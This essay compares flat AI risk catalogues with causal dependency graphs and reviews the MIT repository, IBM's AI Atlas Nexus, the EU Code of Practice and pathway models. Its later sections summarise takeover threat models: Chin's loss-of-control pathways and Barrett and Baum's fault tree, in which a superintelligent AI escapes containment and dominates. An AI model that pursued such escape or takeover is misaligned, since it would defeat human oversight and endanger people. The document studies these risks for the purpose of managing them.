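# AI Risk Taxonomies: Flat Lists or Causal Dependency Graphs

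## What a list of risks records and what a causal graph adds

An AI risk taxonomy classifies the ways AI can cause harm. Researchers, companies and governments use taxonomies to plan safety tests, label incidents and check for dangers they have overlooked. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), which describes the classification that the auditing company Eticas built for its own work, reports that at least 74 taxonomies exist. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects entries from many of them, contains more than 1,700 risks. Most taxonomies are lists, with separate headings for risks such as privacy, misinformation and cyberattacks.

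A causal dependency graph arranges the same material as points joined by arrows. Each point is a risk, a cause of a risk or a resulting harm. An arrow from one point to another represents a claim that changing the first would change the probability or severity of the second.

Nobody can work on 1,700 AI risks at once, so the difference matters to anyone who has to choose among them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes ranking risk-reduction efforts to guide spending among the uses of risk management. With a list, a funder or regulator can score each risk on its own probability and severity and start with the highest score. These scores can miss how one risk affects the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that in a power grid, the lines most likely to bring down the network are not necessarily the largest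 or the most heavily loaded.

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) list 13 categories of risk as groundwork for policymakers to set priorities. They order the categories alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with time and context, and they suspect that connections between the risks could make them more likely and more severe. Their table gives each category a name and a short description, but it doesn't show which categories make which others worse. A causal graph adds this information as arrows between categories. Drawing the arrows takes work and some will be wrong, so the graph is worth having only when it changes a decision enough to justify the effort and the errors.

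### Risk source, event, harm and risk

Suppose a company cuts a chatbot's testing from six weeks to one to release it before a competitor does. A parent asks the chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a child. The answer is several times the safe dose, the parent follows it, and the child suffers liver damage.

The rushed testing is a risk source, a condition that can lead to harm but need not be a harm itself. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in defining a risk source as an element which, alone or in combination, has the potential to give rise to risk. The chatbot's false answer is an event, which is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. The child's injury is the harm, which is the resulting damage to people, institutions or the environment.

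More steps can go in between. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, built a machine-readable vocabulary that separates a consequence, the direct outcome of a risk, from an impact, the effect of that outcome on individuals, society or the environment. Impact in this sense is close to what most people mean by harm. A safety measure can act on the risk source, the risk, the consequence or the impact. For the chatbot, longer testing could act on the risk source, and quick access to a poisons helpline could act on the impact.

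Two definitions of risk are in use. ISO's general standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That effect can be good or bad, so a company's chance of beating its competitor would count as a risk. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and ISO's safety guide, Guide 51, has nearly the same wording. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) does too, arguing that the general standard concerns the management of organisations, while advanced AI also endangers people outside them. The paper also cites an older formula from safety engineering, by Kaplan and Garrick, which has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Most lists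 have room for the likelihood and consequences, but describing the scenario requires causal links.

These distinctions are easy to lose in a catalogue. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that catalogues put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" next to each other, although the first is a mechanism, the second a harm and the third a root cause. A list could likewise have separate entries for the chatbot's insufficient testing, medical misinformation and physical injury, even though all three belong to one causal chain. A funder who gave each entry an equal share would then fund the same chain three times. Sorting the entries is still partly a matter of judgement, and Chin admits to some subjectivity in separating hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, from other risk sources.

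### Forms between a list and a graph

A flat list is a set of risk categories with no recorded relations between them. It can include definitions, examples and scores, and it is useful for checking that nothing is missing. Adding scores does not turn the list into a graph. For example, the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as an illustration, plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks by likelihood and impact, but it positions each one without reference to the others.

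A hierarchy groups risks under headings and subheadings. The Eticas taxonomy has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. At the lowest level, auditors split a risk if it needs two different test methods and merge two risks that they would always test together. A hierarchy can show that one risk is a kind of another but not that one causes another, so as far as causes go it is still a flat list. For example, rushed testing might miss both false medical advice and a fault that leaks users' health records, but a hierarchy would probably put the first under reliability and the second under privacy.

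Labeling risks on several dimensions allows them to be sorted in more than one way. *Astra* (2026) labels each risk by the stage at which it arises, the entity responsible and whether the harm was intended. One of its examples of unintentional harm is a healthcare bot that spreads misinformation because of poor data. Chin uses seven dimensions and attaches safety measures to the values of most of them. For every unintentional risk, for instance, Chin suggests better accountability and the analysis of past failures. This improves on a plain list because one measure can cover many risks. *Astra* calls its scheme a "Causal Taxonomy", but the labels describe where a single risk comes from and do not connect it to any other risk. Even Chin's label "second-order", for risks that arise from the effects of something else, does not specify what that something else is. Chin has to explain separately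 that mass unemployment is the first effect and political instability the second.

A matrix of pairs lists every risk as both a row and a column, and each cell records whether the row's risk affects the column's. If the cells have a direction, the matrix contains the same information as a graph with one arrow per filled cell. The drawback is that the number of judgements grows quickly, from 156 for the 13 categories of Uuk and colleagues to 4,830 for the 70 Eticas subcategories. A matrix also records only pairs, while some harms need three things together, such as a wrong dose, a parent who trusts it and no pharmacist to ask. For these dependencies, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two points.

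A pathway model traces one risk source step by step to one kind of harm. Chin's model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons starts with an AI model that has the relevant capabilities, passes through the release of an agent and ends in mass injury and death. For the chatbot, the steps would be rushed testing, an undetected error about doses, the false answer, the overdose and the injury. Each step is a point where somebody could stop the sequence, and a list doesn't show these points. But if analysts draw each pathway separately, they don't record where pathways meet. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* objects that current methods analyze pathways one at a time, which limits what analysts can learn about how risks combine and amplify each other.

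A directed acyclic graph joins the pathways. Rushed testing now appears once, with one arrow to the false medical advice and another to the leaked records. "Acyclic" means that no route along the arrows leads from a point back to itself. By the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), leaving out an arrow asserts that there is no direct causal link, and *Causal Diagrams* (2017) adds that the graph must include every cause that two of its points share. So while gaps only make a list incomplete, they make a causal graph wrong unless its makers mark which pairs they never examined.

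A causal graph needs feedback loops to represent processes that return to their starting point. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI systems control the water supply that cools AI data centres, so that a single failure could spread far more widely. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, describes its framework as "not intended as a static list of harms". It identifies several loops, including one between misinformation and gaps in governance, and gives such reinforcing loops as one reason single interventions often fail. Loops also make a model harder to calculate. In an acyclic model with exact equations, the starting conditions determine every other value, while a loop may have no stable solution or more than one. The usual remedy is to add time, so that this month's errors affect next month's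 testing and the graph is acyclic again.

### Causal links, semantic mappings and correlations

A diagram that links risks is a causal graph only if the links record causes. Many links in published taxonomies are semantic mappings, which record that two entries mean the same thing or overlap in meaning. The Eticas taxonomy maps its entries to 18 outside frameworks and labels each match as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. For example, its entry on leaks of personal data was an exact match for the privacy-leak category in the MIT repository. Such a mapping stops an auditor from counting one risk twice under two names, but it doesn't show whether one risk causes another. Even "related" means related in subject. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also claim no exact match between a harm and an instruction to assess impacts, because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing.

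Correlation is easy to mistake for a causal link. Two failures are correlated when the probability of both together differs from the product of their separate probabilities. In an invented example, companies rush the testing of 5,000 chatbots and test another 5,000 carefully. Among the rushed chatbots, 18% give dangerous medical advice and 18% leak health records, independently of each other, so 900 have each fault and 162 have both. Among the carefully tested ones, each rate is 2%, so 100 have each fault and 2 have both. Overall, 1,000 chatbots give dangerous advice, 1,000 leak records and 164 do both, compared with the 100 expected if the faults were uncorrelated. A chatbot that leaks records is therefore more likely than average to give dangerous advice, although neither fault causes the other.

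We can tell the difference by asking what would happen after an intervention. Intervening on a cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, means setting its value by a process that overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves the other causal processes alone. If engineers repaired every leak in the example, 1,000 chatbots would still give dangerous advice. If a regulator instead imposed careful testing on all 10,000, whatever their makers' competitors were doing, each fault would fall from 1,000 cases to 200. Someone who knew only the correlation could have paid for the repairs hoping to improve the medical advice.

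Observation alone is less reliable than intervention, because companies that choose to test for longer may also be more careful in other ways. Randomised trials get around this problem by assigning a drug by chance, so that patients' education or health insurance doesn't affect who receives it.

An arrow from one point to another means that, for at least one setting of everything else in the model, intervening on the first changes the second. The arrow from false advice to a child's injury is therefore correct even though the injury happens only if a parent acts on the advice. The arrow does not show how large the effect is, which takes an equation or a number. Whether an arrow is direct depends on which points the model includes. The arrow from rushed testing to false advice is direct until somebody adds the undetected dosing error between them.

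### Kinds of dependence

Four kinds of dependence recur in discussions of AI risk.

- **Shared cause:** one condition raises the probability of several failures, as rushed testing does for false advice and leaked records.
- **Cascade:** one failure triggers the next, as when a wave of overdoses swamps a poisons helpline and other callers cannot get through.
- **Feedback loop:** a chain of causal links returns to its start, as when reports of injuries push the company into a hurried fix whose own poor testing lets in new errors.
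- **Side effect of a safety measure:** a defence against one risk creates or worsens another, as when a filter that blocks every medical question also turns away a parent whose child has already swallowed too much.

Cascades and failures with a common cause can look alike from outside, since both produce several failures close together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes them because shared models or infrastructure can make systems fail simultaneously without one failure causing another. They also need different remedies, since a barrier between two systems may stop a cascade but do nothing about a fault that both already contain. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that interventions in complex systems rearrange the system as well as reducing risk, and that the most consequential harms are often ones the regulation did not target. This argument is general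 and doesn't estimate how often safety measures backfire, but it is a reason to include the measures in the graph.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" refers mainly to the size of the harm and the power of the model, though the term is often confusing because it sounds as if it describes causal links. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through negative effects on areas such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

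In finance, "systemic risk" refers to collapse through interconnected failures. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, defines it as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy. One of its three main criteria for systemic importance is interconnectedness, where distress in one institution makes distress in others more likely. The guidance adds that small institutions can matter collectively if they get into trouble at the same time.

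Uuk and colleagues state the difference and adopt the Act's meaning. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think that meaning is too narrow because the Act looks at the capabilities of single models, while decades of research on finance looked at how components interact. They warn that the compute threshold may miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure. For example, if every hospital in a country used the same modest medical chatbot, its failure could disrupt all of them at once, yet the model behind it might fall well below the threshold. The two meanings overlap. The Act's requirement that a risk can spread along the value chain is partly about propagation, and one of its explanatory recitals mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. But an entry marked "systemic" in a taxonomy that follows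 the Act may be included for its scale alone, with no indication of what other failures it would cause.

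## How existing AI risk taxonomies treat links between risks

The best-known catalogues of AI risk mostly leave out which risks cause which others. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI risk repository* as a living database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. IBM's software tool AI Atlas Nexus joins several taxonomies in one machine-readable graph. Uuk and colleagues and the auditing company Eticas have each published a smaller classification. Official lists include the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, and NIST AI 600-1 (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI from the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

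AI risk taxonomies differ in what a single entry represents, whether they separate causes from harms, whether they record links from one harm to another, and whether they assign strengths to those links.

| Catalogue | What one entry is | Separates causes from harms? | Records links between harms? | Gives links a strength? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues | A category or subcategory copied from an earlier framework | No | Only in the wording of descriptions | No |
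| Systemic risk taxonomy, by Uuk and colleagues | A category of systemic risk, or a source of such risk | Yes, in two tables | Only in the wording of descriptions | No |
| AI Atlas Nexus, by IBM | A risk or a label from one of several taxonomies | No | Not as a field in its risk records | No |
| Eticas taxonomy | A risk that auditors can test for | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A systemic risk | Yes, with a separate list of sources | Only as a characteristic of a single risk | No |
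| NIST AI 600-1 | A risk that generative AI creates or worsens | No | Only in the text | No |

None of the six taxonomies assigns strengths to links between risks, so they lack the numbers needed to calculate how much reducing one risk would reduce another. But several mention causes and effects in their risk descriptions, and readers can identify quite a few links by reading these closely.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

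Slattery and colleagues searched systematically for documents that classify AI risks. The search and the first round of expert advice produced 17,288 articles. They read 91 in full and kept 43, and later recommendations brought the total to 74. They copied the risks from each document in their original wording, taking both broad categories such as "privacy risks" and narrower ones such as a model leaking sensitive information. The 1,725 entries therefore overlap. If ten frameworks warn about leaked data, the database can have ten entries for it.

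The team then sorted the entries in two ways. Its Domain Taxonomy has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, overreliance and environmental harm.

The other scheme is the Causal Taxonomy, which despite its name contains no causal links between risks. It gives each entry three labels. "Entity" records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action, "intent" whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and "timing" whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each label also has the option "other". A chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller would probably be labelled AI, unintentional and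 post-deployment, and so would a chatbot that leaks health records. If rushed testing caused both faults, neither entry would show it. Rushed testing could have its own entry, labelled human and pre-deployment, but it would not be linked to the other two.

The scheme grew out of a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which combined two stages of development with four kinds of cause to produce eight "pathways to dangerous AI". Each pathway is a combination of conditions, such as "after deployment, on purpose", not a sequence of steps. Slattery and colleagues at first kept a variable called "cause" but replaced it because the coders found its scope hard to determine.

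The labels are useful for counting entries. Of those the team could code, 42% list AI systems as the cause and 38% list humans, while 62% place the risk after deployment and 13% before it. These figures describe where writers have looked for risks rather than estimate where harm comes from. Slattery and colleagues say that judging the right balance would require evidence on frequency and severity, which their review does not cover.

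The domains don't separate causes from harms either. One domain includes "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", which are risk sources, since a race between developers or a weak regulator hurts people only through its consequences. The same domain includes "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", a harm that people suffer directly. *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), an earlier preprint whose updated version covers 65 documents, acknowledges that the database does not convey "the interaction across different risks" and does not separate instrumental risks, such as a poorly trained AI, from terminal risks, in which AI causes harm.

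Even so, the subdomain definitions contain many causal claims. On the repository's current web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the definition of security vulnerabilities lists privacy breaches among their results. The definition of privacy compromise says that leaked data can assist identity theft, a form of fraud, which has its own subdomain under malicious actors. These links form a chain of three subdomains across two domains. The definition of competitive dynamics includes a higher risk that developers release unsafe and error-prone systems, which is a causal link to "lack of capability or robustness". Two other subdomains are linked in both directions, since an AI system with the wrong goals may use dangerous capabilities to pursue them, and dangerous capabilities may cause mass harm because a system has the wrong goals.

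A reader could quickly sketch a causal graph from the 24 definitions, but it would be a poor one because the definitions are meant to explain each category, not to list all its effects. The definition of fraud, for instance, includes no effect on other risks, though people who have lost money to a cloned voice may well stop trusting real ones. Database users also can't filter or count links that appear only in the text of the definitions.

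Some information about links disappears during coding. An entry about AI-generated disinformation fits both misinformation and malicious use, but the coders placed each entry only in the most relevant subdomain. This keeps the counts simple but removes a clue that the two subdomains are related. The taxonomy mentions cascades only as one item in its definition of "multi-agent risks", a subdomain for what can go wrong when AI systems interact. A reader who looks up security vulnerabilities therefore won't learn which cascades a vulnerability could start.

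The updates since the preprint have not added links between risks. In the journal version, published in March 2026, Slattery and colleagues again write that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". They did revise the definition of the "other" option under "entity", which now includes risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI systems rather than from either alone. But the option still covers entries whose cause is ambiguous or unstated, so readers cannot tell how much of its 21% share consists of interactions. These interactions also occur within a single risk, so they are not links between risks.

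The newest release of the database, version 4 from December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). One of the frameworks is Chin's paper, which traces how a risk develops step by step. The team's template for extracting risks has fields for a category's name, description, page number and subcategories, but none for the order of events, so it can record Chin's sequences only in the text of a description.

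In April 2026 the project also launched a website that brings its datasets together, showing each subdomain's catalogued risks next to real incidents and governance documents. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) describe this as "co-location rather than synthesis" and leave readers to draw the connections. They also warn that each incident is assigned only one risk domain even though many span several, which limits how well the site could show one harm causing another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's guide to its resources lists collections of incidents, safety measures and laws, and an expert survey on which risks are likely to cause the most severe harm, but no dataset of links between risks.

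### Keeping causes apart from harms

Uuk and colleagues separate causes from harms more clearly than the MIT team does. They list 13 categories of systemic risk in one table and 50 sources, which they define as causal or contributing factors, in another. The sources include the energy needed to train models, races between developers, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

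The tables don't show which sources contribute to which risks. With 50 sources and 13 categories, there are 650 possible pairs. A few links are obvious from the descriptions, such as the link between energy use and environmental harm, but others are much less clear. For example, "Limited human oversight in decisions" might contribute to loss of control, accidents in warfare, discrimination and financial instability. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for more human oversight would want to know how many of these risks it affects.

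Several of the 50 sources of risk describe ways that failures can be linked. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that a few AI models dominate, so the failure of one does wider damage. "Risks from network interconnectivity" covers problems that spread from one part of a network to others, and "combination failures" covers harm from regulatory, management and operational failures together. The literature that Uuk and colleagues reviewed therefore discusses shared causes and cascades, but the table lists the sources alphabetically, so a reader can't see which of the 13 risks algorithmic monoculture would make more likely at the same time.

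Two tables also make it awkward to place anything that is both a cause and an effect. Misalignment, where an AI system's goals differ from what people intended, appears both in the description of the "control" risk and among the sources. Arms races come under the "security" risk, while races to develop AI are a source. I don't consider these repetitions mistakes, because a race can result from political tension and then cause rushed testing. A graph would show the race once, with arrows from its causes and to its effects.

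Some links may also have been lost because Uuk and colleagues reduced 86 documents to two tables in a rapid review. They call the result a first version and do not judge whether the risks are plausible. They reasonably suggest that connections could amplify the risks, but they did not measure this. They also conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. If that is right, policymakers most need to know which sources act together, and the tables do not record this.

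The Eticas taxonomy of July 2026 also separates risks, mechanisms and causes, so an auditor is less likely to count one problem three times. But separating them doesn't record which causes lead to which risks, or through which mechanisms.

The taxonomy divides risks according to how auditors test for them, and auditors usually examine one system at a time. This suits a company that wants its hiring software checked, but is less well suited to correlated failures. If two hospitals use chatbots built on the same faulty model, an audit of either chatbot might find the fault but would not show that both chatbots could fail on the same day.

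### AI Atlas Nexus

AI Atlas Nexus most resembles a causal graph because it is structured as a graph. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), which presents it under its earlier name, Risk Atlas Nexus, describes its aim as linking risks from different taxonomies with AI models, evaluations and safety measures. IBM's *Concepts* page describes the contents as risks from existing taxonomies "and the mappings between them". In a November 2025 demonstration, IBM loaded 556 risks from its own atlas, the MIT repository, NIST's guidance and several other collections.

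Each risk is a record with fixed fields. One field gives the group it belongs to, and five others give its exact, close, broad, narrow and related matches in other taxonomies. There are also fields for relevant actions and for tools that detect the risk, but none for its causes or effects. For example, the record for an evasion attack, in which somebody slightly alters the input to make a model give wrong results, has a broad match with NIST's "information security" and related matches with MIT's security subdomain and the MIT labels "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment". A company could use these mappings to see that its work on evasion attacks also counts towards NIST's category, but not to find out what such an attack leads to.

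Treating the mappings as causal would lead to false conclusions. IBM stores the MIT labels as risks, so one of the risks in the graph is called "AI", and both "toxic output" and "impact on the environment" are related matches for it. A program that followed the links would get from toxic output to environmental damage in two steps, although generating toxic text does not raise a data centre's electricity use. Ranking risks by their number of connections would also mislead. The label "post-deployment" has about 40 related matches, so it would rank as one of the most important risks even though it is not a risk.

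As in the MIT repository, some causal claims appear in the prose. According to a note in the environmental record, training and running large models uses water and energy, which adds to carbon emissions and could worsen climate change. Software can't follow this multi-step chain without first interpreting the text.

The links to actions are more useful for setting priorities. The record for NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" links to 30 recommended actions, including 11 of the 14 for "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content". A funder could reasonably consider the shared actions first, since one of them might reduce both risks. But a "related" action isn't necessarily effective, and the graph doesn't show how much it would reduce either risk.

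Causal fields would be a natural addition to IBM's schema, which maps its definition of a risk to the one in AIRO, a vocabulary that can link a risk to its sources and consequences. IBM's schema also lets an incident record refer to a risk. If enough records each referred to several risks, analysts could see which risks tend to occur together, but not which one caused the other.

### Official documents

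Among the official documents, the EU Code of Practice comes closest to asking for causal links. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists risk sources separately, including a model's capabilities and tendencies. It also gives "compounding or cascading" as one characteristic for recognising systemic risks. Signatories must model each systemic risk by setting out the pathways through which it could come about.

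This improves on a plain list, but "compounding or cascading" still describes one risk at a time. A company can apply it to cyberattacks without naming anything that a cyberattack would set off. The modelling also treats each risk separately. If thieves steal a model and remove its safeguards, the theft belongs in the pathway for cyberattacks, but it also makes biological weapons easier to develop. Separate risk models for the two could each be sound and still miss this connection.

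NIST AI 600-1 lists 12 risks of different kinds. "Environmental impacts" is a harm, while "value chain and component integration", which concerns parts and data from outside suppliers, is a risk source that could contribute to most of the others. The document warns that when many organisations rely on the same model, their systems become more prone to correlated failures, but it doesn't specify which of the 12 risks would then occur together.

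The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These headings give some causal information, since they distinguish deliberate abuse, faulty systems and the effects of wide adoption. Like MIT's three labels, they describe where each risk comes from but not how one risk affects another. For example, they don't show whether growing dependence on AI would make a malfunction more damaging.

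### What the lists are good at

The strongest argument for these lists is that they expose gaps. In the 65-document version of the MIT review, Slattery and colleagues checked every document against the 24 subdomains. The median document covered 8, and the most thorough, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covered 19. In the 74-document version, the average is 8 and the maximum is 20. A company that used a typical framework as its checklist would miss two thirds of the subdomains and could not tell from the framework alone that they were missing.

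In the 65-document version, 63% of documents mention unfair discrimination, but only 21% mention competitive dynamics, 16% the pollution of the information ecosystem and 5% multi-agent risks. Broad headings can hide gaps in coverage. NIST AI 600-1 touches all seven domains but only 10 of the 24 subdomains, so a reviewer who checked only the domains would think it complete.

Coverage is a limited measure, however. A document gets credit for a subdomain whether it has one sentence on it or fifty pages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which is largely about how the failures of AI systems interact, gets credit for only one subdomain, so a document can score low because it concentrates on links between risks. The 24 subdomains also come from the documents they are used to measure, so they would probably omit any danger that none of those documents mentions.

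Slattery and colleagues left out work on a single category of risk and work that discusses sources of risk at a high level of abstraction. These exclusions make sense in a search for classifications, but they may have removed some of the research most likely to describe causes. The lack of links between risks in their database is therefore weak evidence that nobody has studied those links.

A causal graph of risks requires a good list of them first. A graph built from a typical framework would start with a third of the subdomains, and the missing ones could include shared causes. For example, about four in five of the 65 documents leave out competitive dynamics. If a race to release a product led to both false medical advice and leaked health records, a graph based on one of those documents could omit that shared cause.

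Lists also help settle what terms mean. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A causal link from software vulnerabilities to privacy is plausible for leaks, but much less so for surveillance that a government has openly ordered. People who use the word in different senses can therefore disagree about the link even when they agree on the facts.

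Making a list also takes judgement. One reviewer extracted each entry in the MIT repository and another coded it, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. But a mistake in one row doesn't affect the other rows, and neither does adding a row, so the repository has grown from about 770 entries in August 2024 to 1,725 without anyone having to reconsider how each new risk affects the old ones. In a matrix of causal links, adding a 25th subdomain to the existing 24 would require 48 new judgements, one in each direction for each existing subdomain.

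## AI risk models that draw causal pathways

Some researchers have drawn the causal links that the catalogues leave out. Their models range from a vocabulary for documenting a single AI system to calculations of the yearly damage from cyberattacks. Most trace one risk in detail but not its effects on other risks. In some models an arrow marks a step in an imagined scenario, while in one it may only mark a reason to revise a probability.

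### Causal chains for documenting one system

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) is a machine-readable vocabulary that distinguishes a risk's consequence from its impact. Golpayegani and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin built it to help companies document their systems under the EU's AI Act. Its companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies more specific terms. A system's description links a risk source to a risk, the risk to its consequence, and the consequence to its impact. Each link is a causal claim about one system in one use.

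The team took its definitions from the Act and from ISO standards, then described three cases by hand. One is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same person. Victims answer a questionnaire, and in AIRO's terms its ambiguous questions and timing are risk sources because they could distort the answers. The risk is an inaccurate or biased prediction, the consequence is that a victim gets no police protection, and the impact is on that victim's health and safety. Officers could raise a score that looked too low, which was meant as a safety measure, but in most cases they trusted the system despite warning signs.

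A list entry such as "inaccurate prediction" would contain much less information than the chain, which shows that the police could rewrite the questions, improve the predictions or train officers to doubt them. The chain also links a system's lack of capability with people's overreliance on it, two problems that the MIT repository puts in separate subdomains. Here the harm comes from both, since a wrong score matters far less if officers overrule it.

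VAIR arranges 402 classes in hierarchies, including 44 kinds of risk source, 4 consequences and 5 impacts, but neither VAIR nor AIRO specifies which causes lead to which harms. Whoever documents a system has to supply those links. If many companies recorded rushed testing under the same term, a program could collect all the risks they had linked to it and produce a causal graph across risks, but this depends on companies publishing compatible records. Uptake so far is mostly among researchers. Of 63 works citing AIRO that the team analysed in 2026, 22 reused the vocabulary.

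### Chin's six pathways to catastrophe

Chin draws the causal steps for six particular catastrophes. Each risk first gets a rating on seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether somebody means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want.
- **Entity:** whether the risk comes from humans, AI systems or both.
- **Polarity:** whether it comes from one agent or from several interacting.
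- **Linearity:** whether the causes run in a line or involve feedback loops, cascades and other interactions.
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over onto others.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect.

Linearity and order describe causal structure, but only as labels. The ratings also involve judgement. For example, Chin rates the order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in one place and "first-order" in another.

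The next step reduces each risk to a hazard, an event and a consequence.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with the relevant capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model that can carry out cyberattacks | An attack | Damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, more international conflict |
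| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | A destabilised geopolitical environment | Almost any trigger | Conflict and war |

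Chin then fills in the steps with a flowchart. For gradual loss of control, it follows a published scenario of a transition to an economy dominated by AI. AI systems become capable at many tasks, so people and companies use them widely. The systems displace humans from economically viable jobs, and people without work can no longer afford what they need to survive. Humanity loses its autonomy without any single AI having seized power. Chin points out that it is hard to intervene at the start of this chain because people largely want capable AI. Most of the work would have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

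Each arrow means that one step leads to the next in an example scenario. Chin gives no probabilities and warns that other scenarios are possible for every risk. The example scenario for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction.

The six pathways are separate, but the table shows several places where they could meet. The pathway for sudden loss of control includes bioweapons, which belong to the first row. The consequences of a cyberattack include international conflict, which is close to the hazard in the last row. The pathway for gradual loss of control includes mass displacement of workers, which could cause the political instability in Chin's example of a second-order effect. Chin acknowledges that real risks are more connected than this analysis shows and gives an example in which an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous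 weapons system.

Joining the charts could change how a safety measure is valued. Better cyber defence prevents damage to infrastructure and supply chains in the cyber pathway, but in a joined graph it might also lower the chance of a war. A funder comparing it with carbon removal would want to count both benefits. But a scenario showing how one event could lead to another is weak evidence that it usually does, so each link between pathways would still need an estimate of its likelihood.

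### Fault trees and superintelligence

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards to the combinations of events that could produce it. Its branches meet at AND gates, where all the events below must happen for the event above to happen, or at OR gates, where any one of them is enough. The method comes from engineering, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of reactor safety in the United States.

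Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. Their scenario begins with a "seed AI", which can make itself more intelligent again and again. Near the top of the tree, an AND gate joins six conditions:

- it is possible to reach superintelligence in this way
- people build a seed AI
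- containment fails, so the AI gains enough power to dominate the world
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely

Preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent the catastrophe. The model also has OR gates further down. For instance, a seed AI could satisfy the second condition either by having a new design or by emulating a human brain.

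Barrett and Baum do not know whether some gates should be AND or OR, so they mark them "AND/OR?" in the tree. For example, developers might try to make an AI's goals safe with some measures built in before launch and others taken while the AI improves itself. Either set of measures might be enough, or the AI might be safe only if both work.

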